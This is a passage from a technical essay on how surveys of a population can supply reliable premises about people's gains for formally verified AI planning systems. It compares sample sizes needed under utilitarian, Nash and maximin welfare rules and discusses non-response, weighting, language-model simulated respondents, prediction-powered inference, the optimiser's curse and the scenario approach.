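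The same method works for the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the silent people gains nothing. If all of them gain 1, the mean is $0.60^{0.7}$, or about 0.70. The lowest gain could be anything from 0 to 0.60. The table repeats the calculation for lower non-response and for a Nash rule that counts any gain below 0.01 as 0.01.

| Share who do not answer | Mean gain | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with floor | Lowest gain |
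|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |

The range of possible values for the mean narrows in proportion as non-response falls. If these figures describe policy A, and engineers can guarantee that policy B gives everybody 0.55, the agency can be sure which policy the utilitarian rule ranks higher once fewer than 8.3 per cent of people are missing. Under the Nash and maximin rules, it cannot be sure while even one person is missing. A floor makes the Nash rule behave more like the utilitarian one, but has the drawback described earlier.

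These ranges ignore sampling error, which is usually the smaller problem. In an employment survey that Horowitz and Manski examine, 18.4 per cent of the 6,812 people sampled did not answer, and 78.0 per cent of those who did had jobs. The true employment rate could lie anywhere between 63.6 and 82.1 per cent, and sampling error adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to each end of that range. Manski (2023) argues in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that this kind of uncertainty, which unlimited data would not remove, is generally a more serious obstacle than sampling error to choosing policies for a population.

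Worst-case ranges can look absurdly wide. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recalculate a US presidential poll in which 1.4 per cent of the voters whom the pollsters called responded. The conventional result was 54.4 per cent for Trump, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the other 98.6 per cent of voters, it becomes 50.1 per cent, plus or minus 49.3. (Their margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, so it is not a 95 per cent interval.)

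The silent voters almost certainly do not all support one candidate, and even the worst of the vaccination surveys was wrong by 17 points, not 49. But a pollster who wants a narrower range must defend an assumption about the people who did not answer. Even the modest assumption that they were up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than the respondents gives an estimate of 49.5 per cent, plus or minus 5.1, which removes his lead.

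An assumption about averages helps the utilitarian rule much more than the Nash and maximin rules. Suppose the agency can justify assuming that the mean gain of the silent 30 per cent is within 0.1 of the respondents' mean gain. The population's mean gain is then between 0.57 and 0.63. But the assumption would still hold if a sixth of the silent people gained nothing and the rest gained 0.60, which would make both the geometric mean and the lowest gain zero.

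### When the worst-off are the hardest to reach

The circumstances that make a policy bad for someone may also stop them from answering. A person on a ventilator may be too ill for an interview, and someone whose power is off cannot fill in an online form.

Suppose the 100,000 people whom policy A treats badly gain 0.00001, which makes B the correct Nash choice, and suppose they are half as likely to answer as everybody else. They then make up about 0.5 per cent of respondents instead of 1 per cent. The estimated mean gain under A rises only from 0.594 to 0.597, and the utilitarian choice is still correct. But the Nash rule picks B only if more than 0.79 per cent of the sample are badly treated, so it wrongly picks A in more than 99.9 per cent of samples of 10,000. In large samples, the Nash choice is wrong once these people are about 21 per cent less likely to answer than others.

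Meng's identity explains the difference. It applies to both gains and their logarithms, and because there are only two kinds of people here, both have the same correlation with answering. But the standard deviation of gains is 1.4 times A's lead over B in mean gain, while the standard deviation of log gains is 48 times B's lead over A in mean log gain.

The maximin rule can cope with a low response rate if the rate is above zero. With the 100,000 half as likely to answer, the agency needs about 595 answers instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of including one of them. If they never answer, no number is enough. As with sampling error, the lowest answer can only be too high. (Meng mentions that defining a counterpart of his correlation for a population's minimum was still an open problem in 2018.)

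### Weighting the answers

Most survey organisations correct for non-response by weighting. If young men make up 10 per cent of the population but 5 per cent of the respondents, each young man's answer counts double. This resembles stratified sampling, except that the organisation adjusts for the imbalance after the survey. Weighting removes the bias if, within each category, the people who answered have the same average gain as those who did not.

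If the agency had a register of people who rely on medical equipment at home, it could solve the problem above by doubling the weight of everyone on the register, which would restore their correct share of 1 per cent. But suppose only a tenth of the people on the register answer. They have good backup batteries and gain 0.50 under A, while the rest gain 0.00001. B is the right Nash choice, but the weighted estimate of A's geometric mean is 0.599, so the agency would pick A.

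Nobody can tell from the respondents' answers alone whether this has happened. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race as well as age and sex, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. In the employment survey, the official weights raised the estimated employment rate from 78.0 to 79.6 per cent. The higher figure would be right only if 86.7 per cent of the non-respondents had jobs. But Horowitz and Manski point out that another study had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the survey. The weights therefore probably moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

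Weighting the answers does not improve the maximin estimate, because the lowest answer in the sample is the same whatever its weight.

### Following up people who did not answer

The agency could instead choose some non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by visiting them at home. Suppose it invites 10,000 people and 3,000 do not answer. It picks 300 of them and gets answers from 240. The share of the population it knows nothing about falls from 30 to 6 per cent, and the worst-case range for the mean narrows from 0.30 to 0.06. The small size of the follow-up group adds less than 0.01 to the standard error. Inviting another 90,000 people in the original way would leave the range at 0.30.

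Follow-up helps less with the other two rules. If the 240 also gain 0.60, the geometric mean could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.62, because one of the remaining 6 per cent might gain nothing. With a floor of 0.01, the range is 0.47 to 0.62, which is a real improvement. For a maximin rule, follow-up helps mainly because the agency may find somebody who does badly.

People who refuse a detailed interview may still answer a simpler question. *Bounds on Quantiles in the Presence of Full and Partial Item Nonresponse* uses answers given as ranges instead of figures to narrow the bounds on a distribution. If all the silent 30 per cent confirmed that they gain at least 0.3, the lower limit would rise from 0.42 to 0.51 for the mean, from 0 to 0.49 for the geometric mean, and from 0 to 0.30 for the lowest gain. Rough answers from everyone would therefore help the Nash and maximin rules more than exact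 answers from most people, but a single refusal would return the lower limits on the geometric mean and the lowest gain to zero.

### Predicting the missing answers with language models

A cheaper method is to give a language model details about a person who did not answer, such as their age, region and education, and ask it to answer as that person would. Researchers call the results simulated respondents or silicon samples.

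In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a US diet survey of about 8,500 people and on two questions from Pew's panel, with roughly 650 to 700 people each. They used four fairly small models and four methods, two using prompts and two using further training. The simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 per cent of the true value, depending on the method.

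Those models are now old, but newer tests have found serious failures too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) compared four language models with simple statistical methods on two large surveys of social attitudes and values. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple method. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports four experiments with models that imitate particular people. The simulated answers came within about two points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating and on voting for Congress, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. An AI system that plans would mostly need answers about policies that nobody has polled on. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

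More training on survey data can help. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), one such method reduced the amount of real data needed by 53 to 69 per cent.

The errors seem to be worst for minorities and for people with unusual answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites evidence that models overestimate how well a person's demographic identity predicts their attitudes. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes a way to make simulated answers more coherent, but warns that these answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

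If a model's predictions vary too little, the mean can be right while the estimates for the other two rules are badly wrong. Suppose a model predicts each person's expected gain under A as accurately as possible, but nothing in its data identifies the 100,000. It predicts 0.594 for everybody. The mean is exactly right, but the geometric mean appears to be 0.594 instead of 0.54, and the lowest gain appears to be 0.594 instead of 0.00001. Drawing varied predictions at random would fix this only if the agency already knew how many people gain almost nothing, which is what it is trying to find out.

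### Correcting predictions with real answers

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real answers to correct a large number of predicted ones. Suppose a model predicts an average gain of 0.59 for a million people. The agency then interviews 500 people at random, for whom the model predicted an average gain of 0.58, and finds that their average gain is 0.50. The predictions are 0.08 too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.59 − 0.08 = 0.51.

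In general, with predictions $\hat g_i$ for $N'$ people and real answers from $n$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat U_\lambda=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\lambda\hat g_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g_j-\lambda\hat g_j\right)$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agency relies on the model. At 0 it ignores the predictions, and at 1 it uses them in full. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided both groups are random samples of the population, because the model's average error appears in both sums and cancels. The variance is

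$$\frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat g)}{N'}+\frac{\text{Var}(g-\lambda\hat g)}{n}$$

The first term is negligible when there are many predictions. With the best $\lambda$, the second is $(1-c^2)\sigma^2/n$, where $c$ is the correlation between predicted and real gains. A correlation of about 0.71 halves this term compared with using no predictions, which is the same reduction as doubling the number of real answers.

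Krsteski and colleagues corrected their simulated averages with 100 real answers. With $\lambda$ chosen from the data, the average error fell to between 3 and 5 per cent, mostly because of the 100 answers themselves. Adding the model's predictions improved precision as much as collecting 1 to 7 per cent more answers would on average, and at most 14 per cent more, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the predictions made the estimates less precise than the 100 answers alone. The experiment also suggests that an agency with few real answers should use most of them for correction rather than for training the model.

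This method corrects the model's errors but does not remove coverage error. Krsteski and colleagues drew their 100 people at random from those who had taken part in the surveys, so they did not test it on non-respondents. If people who answer differ from people who do not, the correction makes the predictions match only those who answer. To avoid this, an agency would have to take its real answers from a follow-up sample of non-respondents. The model could then make the estimates from those answers slightly more precise, so that the 240 answers in the earlier example might give the precision of about 270.

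For the Nash rule, the agency can apply the same formula to logarithms, as long as nobody's gain is zero. But the correction depends on the few real answers from people with almost no gain, whom a random sample of 100 often misses. The maximin rule has no average to correct, and a low predicted gain is at most a reason to interview that person.

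## How large a sample a formal specification needs

A verifier takes the specification's statements about people's gains as premises and cannot check the survey behind them. The agency therefore has to derive a precise premise from its survey and state how likely that premise is to be wrong.

### What to fix before the survey

For the running example, a premise might read: "Among the ten million people on the January register, each counted as one party, the mean gain under policy A is between 0.584 and 0.604, with 95 per cent confidence." This specifies the population, the parties, the rule, the accuracy and the confidence. If the agency wants to rank policies, it also has to specify the smallest margin between them that matters to it.

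It should fix all of these before it sees any answers. Otherwise it could try three rules and ten ways of grouping people, then report whichever of the 30 results suits the policy it prefers. If each result has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one is wrong.

A claim is hard to interpret without a stated confidence level. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If failures are independent, "probably" means with 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, one can conclude only that the rate is below three per million miles.

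The margin matters because close comparisons are expensive. Suppose the agency asks the same people about two policies and picks the one with the higher average gain. If the true margin is at least $\Delta$, Hoeffding's bound guarantees the right choice with probability $1-\delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the sample needs about 2,400 people for a margin of 0.05, 60,000 for a margin of 0.01 and 1.5 million for a margin of 0.002. The agency can decide in advance to treat any smaller margin as a tie, and to break ties by, say, the average gain of the worst-off 1 per cent.

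### Turning an estimate into a premise

The simplest premise is a lower confidence bound. If the specification requires a mean gain above some level, only overestimates are dangerous, so the agency can use the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$U \ge \hat U - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 people and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.039. If the estimate for A is 0.594, the specification can state that A's mean gain is at least 0.555. This bound is just high enough to rank A above B if engineers can guarantee that B gives everybody 0.55.

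Data from the same 1,000 people cannot support the corresponding premise for the Nash rule, even with a floor of 0.01 on gains. If the badly treated people gain 0.01, the estimated geometric mean under A is 0.576, but its lower bound is 0.48. For the maximin rule, the lower bound is zero whatever the sample contains.

The agency could instead give the verifier a set of possible values and require the policy to pass for each. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows sets of specifications. They suggest a similar approach to human behaviour, in which the world model specifies a set of things people might do and the verifier checks them all.

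Suppose a policy gives one group an average gain of 0.60 and another 0.20, and a survey shows that the second group makes up between 8 and 12 per cent of the population. The mean gain is then between 0.552 and 0.568. If the policy has to reach a minimum mean gain for every share in that range, it passes with a minimum of 0.55 but fails with 0.56, because the mean falls below 0.56 when the second group's share is above the midpoint of 10 per cent.

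Cousins (2023) analyses this kind of caution in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*. If the true shares are in the set, the worst case over the set is a lower bound on welfare. With gains between 0 and 1, the best score the agency can certify is below the best true score by at most the width of the set, which is 0.08 here because each group's share can vary by 0.04. Cousins also shows that taking the worst case over weights does not make the score more sensitive to errors in the group averages, so the general bound on the number of interviews stays the same.

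The guarantee covers any population whose shares lie within the set, so the agency could also use one specification in several regions, or keep using it as a region's population changes. It would still need group averages that hold in each region.

### A proof with an uncertain premise

Suppose the verifier proves that, if the survey's premise is true, the system breaks its specification with probability at most $\eta$. If the premise is false with probability at most $\delta$, then

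$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \delta+\eta$$

This probability covers the random draw of the sample as well as the system's behaviour. With $\eta$ at one in a million and 95 per cent confidence in the survey, the limit is 0.050001. The risk from sampling is 50,000 times as large as the risk that remains after the proof.

A sampling error also persists. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that passes the verifier then satisfies its specification over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a thousand steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00005, this bound is about 95 per cent. A survey with 95 per cent confidence leads to the same figure, but its error occurs once, when the agency draws the sample, and then affects every step. The system's later behaviour may not reveal the error, because the system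 still satisfies the faulty specification.

Repeating the survey helps keep the specification current, but each survey adds a chance of error. If an agency runs a separate survey with 95 per cent confidence every year for ten years, the chance that all ten premises are true could be as low as 60 per cent. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, the agency could limit the risk of error in each survey to 0.5 per cent. For an accuracy of 0.01, this raises the required sample for each survey from 18,445 people to about 30,000.

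The sample needed to estimate a mean grows slowly as the required confidence rises. An accuracy of 0.01 with a $\delta$ of one in a million takes about 72,500 people, four times as many as at 95 per cent confidence. The agency can get this higher confidence without more interviews if it accepts a wider margin. A sample of 18,445 people is within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, and within 0.02 with a $\delta$ of less than one in a million. In the running example A leads B by about 0.044, so the wider margin is still narrow enough to rank A above B.

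A small sample is not enough for the maximin rule, because the outcome can depend on a single person. To reduce the chance of missing a particular person to one in a million, the agency can leave out only ten people from a population of ten million.

A very small $\delta$ can also give a false impression of safety, because it covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample by chance. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that non-respondents differ enough from respondents to make the premise false. Reducing $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million then lowers the total risk only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. Beyond a certain point, money for a larger sample is better spent on following up non-respondents.

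Listing such assumptions next to the certificate would help. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the premises behind their safety claims, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. A regulator might well ask who was missing from the register, even though the arithmetic in Hoeffding's bound is hard to dispute.

### Checking many policies at once

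An AI system that plans needs accurate estimates for many policies at once. The agency can guarantee this with the same argument as for many groups, which statisticians call the union bound. With $K$ policies, it is enough to interview

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

people. For an accuracy of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, one policy takes 18,445 people, a hundred take about 41,500 and a million take about 87,500. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, use the same argument to choose among engineering designs. They point out that a long list of designs can come from dividing each of several settings into levels. Ten settings with a hundred levels each make $10^{20}$ policies, and about 249,000 people would be enough for all of them.

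However, the formula assumes that the agency knows each person's gain under every policy, and nobody can answer a million questions. The agency would have to ask each person a few questions and use a model to predict the rest. If utilities are weighted sums of a policy's features, about 40 comparisons might be enough, as in the heart transplant study. The union bound does not cover errors in that model, and an optimising system may tend to select policies for which the model overstates people's gains.

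The agency should also fix the list before the survey. If the system looks at the answers and then invents a policy that suits the people in the sample, the bound covers that policy only if $K$ includes every policy the system might have invented.

### The optimiser's curse

Estimates tend to overrate the policy that looks best, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimating a policy's value makes it more likely to rank first.

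Suppose a million policies all have a true mean gain of 0.50, gains under each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and an agency estimates the means from a survey of 1,000 people, with errors that are independent across policies. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0095, but the highest estimate will be about 0.546. If the agency applied the usual 95 per cent margin of error to that policy alone, it would be confident that the policy's mean gain was above 0.52. The union bound avoids this mistake because its margin of error covers every policy at once, including the one with the highest estimate.

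The curse also favours policies about which the agency knows little. Suppose true mean gains vary across policies with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation $v$ of 0.05. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the best prediction for a policy with estimate $\hat U$ and standard error $s$ is

$$0.50+\frac{v^2}{v^2+s^2}\,(\hat U-0.50)$$

One policy's estimate of 0.66, with a standard error of 0.08, shrinks to about 0.545. A second policy's estimate of 0.62, with a standard error of 0.01, shrinks only to 0.615, so the second policy is the better choice.

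*Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2026) studies a planner who changes spending on many policies at once, such as job training and food stamps, and has a noisy estimate of each policy's benefits and costs. The plug-in rule treats these estimates as the true values. Moon proves that in some cases the rule's loss, relative to what is achievable, does not shrink to zero as the number of policies grows, because the planner can keep moving money in the wrong direction on a constant share of them. More precise studies of each policy would solve this problem.

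The proposed remedy is empirical Bayes, which estimates the distribution of true effects from all the policies together and uses it to shrink each estimate. If the analyst assumes the right family of distributions, the loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of policies. In an application to 127 policies, the estimated welfare effects were positive for the empirical Bayes rules and negative for the plug-in rule.

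These results concern a weighted sum of benefits and small changes in spending, so they apply to a rule close to the utilitarian one. Moon also assumes that the true effects of policies are independent draws from a distribution that depends only on the type of policy. An AI system that searches for unusual policies may break this assumption, since the policies it proposes need not resemble those people have already studied.

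A simpler defence is to choose a policy with one sample and test it with another. The second sample was not used to choose the policy, so its estimate is unbiased and the formula for a single policy applies. An agency could let a system search through any number of policies and then interview 18,445 new people about the winner. They would answer questions about only that policy, so the agency would mostly not need to model their preferences.

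If the winner fails the test, the system may propose another, and the agency then has to allow for repeated attempts. Alamo and colleagues analyse this procedure for a requirement with the same form as a quantile floor. Suppose at most 1 per cent of people may fall below the floor, and a policy passes only if nobody in a new sample does. One version of their method requires about

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{6\delta}$$

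people for the $k$-th attempt. At 95 per cent confidence, that is 350 people for the first attempt and 1,271 for the hundredth, or about 108,000 for all hundred. If the agency could list the hundred policies in advance, 757 people would be enough, provided that each of them answered about every policy.

A test that permits no failures can be too strict. In one example from Alamo and colleagues, a design is allowed to fail in up to 10 per cent of cases, and the best design fails in 7.4 per cent. Their formula implies that a zero-failure test has at most about a 2 per cent chance of passing even one design in a million attempts. They recommend larger test samples that allow some failures. This also seems right for surveys, since a few people will probably do badly under every policy.

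### The scenario approach

The agency can sometimes use the same sample to choose a policy and to certify it. The scenario approach, from robust optimisation in engineering, finds the best design that works in every situation in a random sample. It then gives an upper bound on the probability that the design fails in a new situation. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies it to control systems, and *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) to safety checks on systems whose inner workings are unknown.

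For a survey, each person is a scenario. Suppose a policy consists of $d$ numerical settings, and a person's constraint is that their gain must be at least some floor. The agency interviews $n$ people at random and finds the cheapest settings that satisfy all of them. Alamo and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of the population falls below the floor under these settings if

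$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom ni\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\delta$$

With one setting, this reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$, the condition behind the rule of three. More settings require a larger sample because the agency has used the sample to choose the policy. In a problem of this kind, at most $d$ of the sampled people determine the solution. Removing any of the others would not change it, so they provide something like an independent test.

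Suppose a grid controller sets how much power each of ten types of district keeps in a shortage. The agency wants the cheapest plan that leaves at most 1 per cent of people with a gain below 0.5. Each person in the sample has to say which supply levels would give them a gain of at least 0.5. At 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula requires about 1,570 people. It would require 299 if there were only one setting, and about 11,700 if there were a hundred. With ten settings, reducing $\delta$ to one in a million raises the sample only to about 3,260.

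The result depends on a convexity condition, which requires that anyone above the floor under two plans is also above it under any compromise between them. This is plausible when more power always helps but each extra unit helps less. It fails for somebody who needs one uninterrupted half of the day for dialysis at home. They could manage with an hour's power cut in the morning or in the evening, but not with half an hour in each. It also fails if a setting is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to build a new line.

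The cost must be linear in the settings, or the agency must rewrite the problem to make it linear, and the range of permitted settings must be convex. The problem must also have a solution for every possible sample. This condition fails if even one person would fall below the floor under every plan. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, the agency needs a fixed rule for choosing between them. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) reports that the bound is exact for one class of convex problems and that similar results exist for non-convex ones.

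If convexity fails, the agency can return to a finite list. For the $10^{20}$ policies made from ten settings with a hundred levels each, the union bound requires a sample of 4,881 people. With 95 per cent confidence, every policy on the list that keeps all of them above the floor is acceptable, even if the system fails to find the cheapest one. Estimating the mean gain of each policy to within 0.01 would take far more people, because here the agency only has to rule out policies that leave more than 1 per cent of people below the floor. Under another formula from Alamo and colleagues, the agency could allow up to 20 people in the sample to fall below the floor if it sampled about 11,300.

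Like the quantile floor, both methods ignore how far below the floor people are. They also need a random sample of the whole population. To enlarge the sample, a survey agency has to find more people, whereas engineers can often generate more scenarios on a computer.

### Sample sizes for each rule

The next table lists the rules and their substitutes for a population of ten million. It assumes that the survey reaches everyone selected and that people report their gains exactly. Each row is for one policy unless noted, and only the maximin row accounts for the population's finite size.

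| Rule and claim | Sample, $\delta$ = 5% | Sample, $\delta$ = one in a million | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, mean within 0.05 | 738 | 2,902 | Gains between 0 and 1 |
| Utilitarian, mean within 0.01 | 18,445 | 72,500 | Gains between 0 and 1 |
| Utilitarian, a million policies within 0.01 | 87,500 | 141,600 | List fixed in advance, every gain known |
| Nash over individuals | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | None about low gains |
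| Nash with a floor of 0.01, mean logarithm within 0.05 | 15,647 | 61,500 | Gains comparable between people |
| Power mean with $p=0.1$, within 0.05 | 2,900 | 18,000 | Normal approximation, gains comparable |
| Maximin over individuals, lowest gain above zero | 9.5 million | 9,999,990 | None about low gains |
| Quantile floor, at most 1% below, none seen | 299 | 1,375 | Floor fixed in advance |
| Mean gain of worst-off 1%, within 0.05 | 756,000 | 3.0 million | Proven bound, least favourable case |
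| Maximin over 100 groups, within 0.05 | 165,900 | 382,300 | Equal samples from groups fixed in advance |
| Nash over 100 equally weighted groups, within 0.05 | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | None about low group averages |
| Scenario approach, at most 1% below a floor | 1,570 | 3,260 | Ten settings, convexity |

The rows give sample sizes for different questions, so a smaller number does not make a rule better. The quantile floor needs a small sample because it leaves up to 100,000 people unprotected. The two Nash rows that require nearly everyone are worst cases. A much smaller sample can be enough if the agency has good evidence that nobody's gain, or no group's average, is close to zero.

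The figures for the mean and for group averages still hold when answers contain random errors, provided the answers stay between 0 and 1 and each person's errors average out to zero. Hoeffding's bound then applies to the answers themselves, so the formula for the mean already allows for low reliability. But random errors bias the estimates for the Nash rule and the quantile floor, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

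The figures refer to completed interviews, so with a response rate of 3 per cent the agency would have to approach about 615,000 people to get 18,445 answers. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the kind of people who respond.

### How large public-input exercises have been

AI developers have begun to ask the public how their systems should behave, usually on a much smaller scale. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, worked with OpenAI to consult 1,000 Americans. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, this demographically representative group spent two weeks ranking statements about making AI safe and submitting their own. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Respondents' views largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI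 changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further by presenting a method for using public input to train a language model.

A truly random sample of 1,000 people would give the mean gain under one policy to within about 0.04, at 95 per cent confidence. If nobody in the sample fell below a floor, the agency could say with the same confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the population did, though that could still be nearly 30,000 people in a population of ten million. An estimate for the worst-off 1 per cent would be based on only about ten people's answers.

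Accuracy falls when the same sample is used for many questions. With a hundred questions, each average is within only about 0.064 of its true value. If the 1,000 people came in equal numbers from 20 countries, the average for any one country would be within about 0.19, or 0.26 if all 20 had to be accurate together.

The actual exercises cannot support even the claims that a random sample could, because ranking statements about AI safety does not measure how much a person would gain from a particular policy compared with having no agreement. Matching a sample to the population's demographics may also fail to remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part.

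Samples of this size can still reveal objections. If 1 per cent of people object to some behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes some of them, and a developer that asks the right question can learn of the objection and respond to it.
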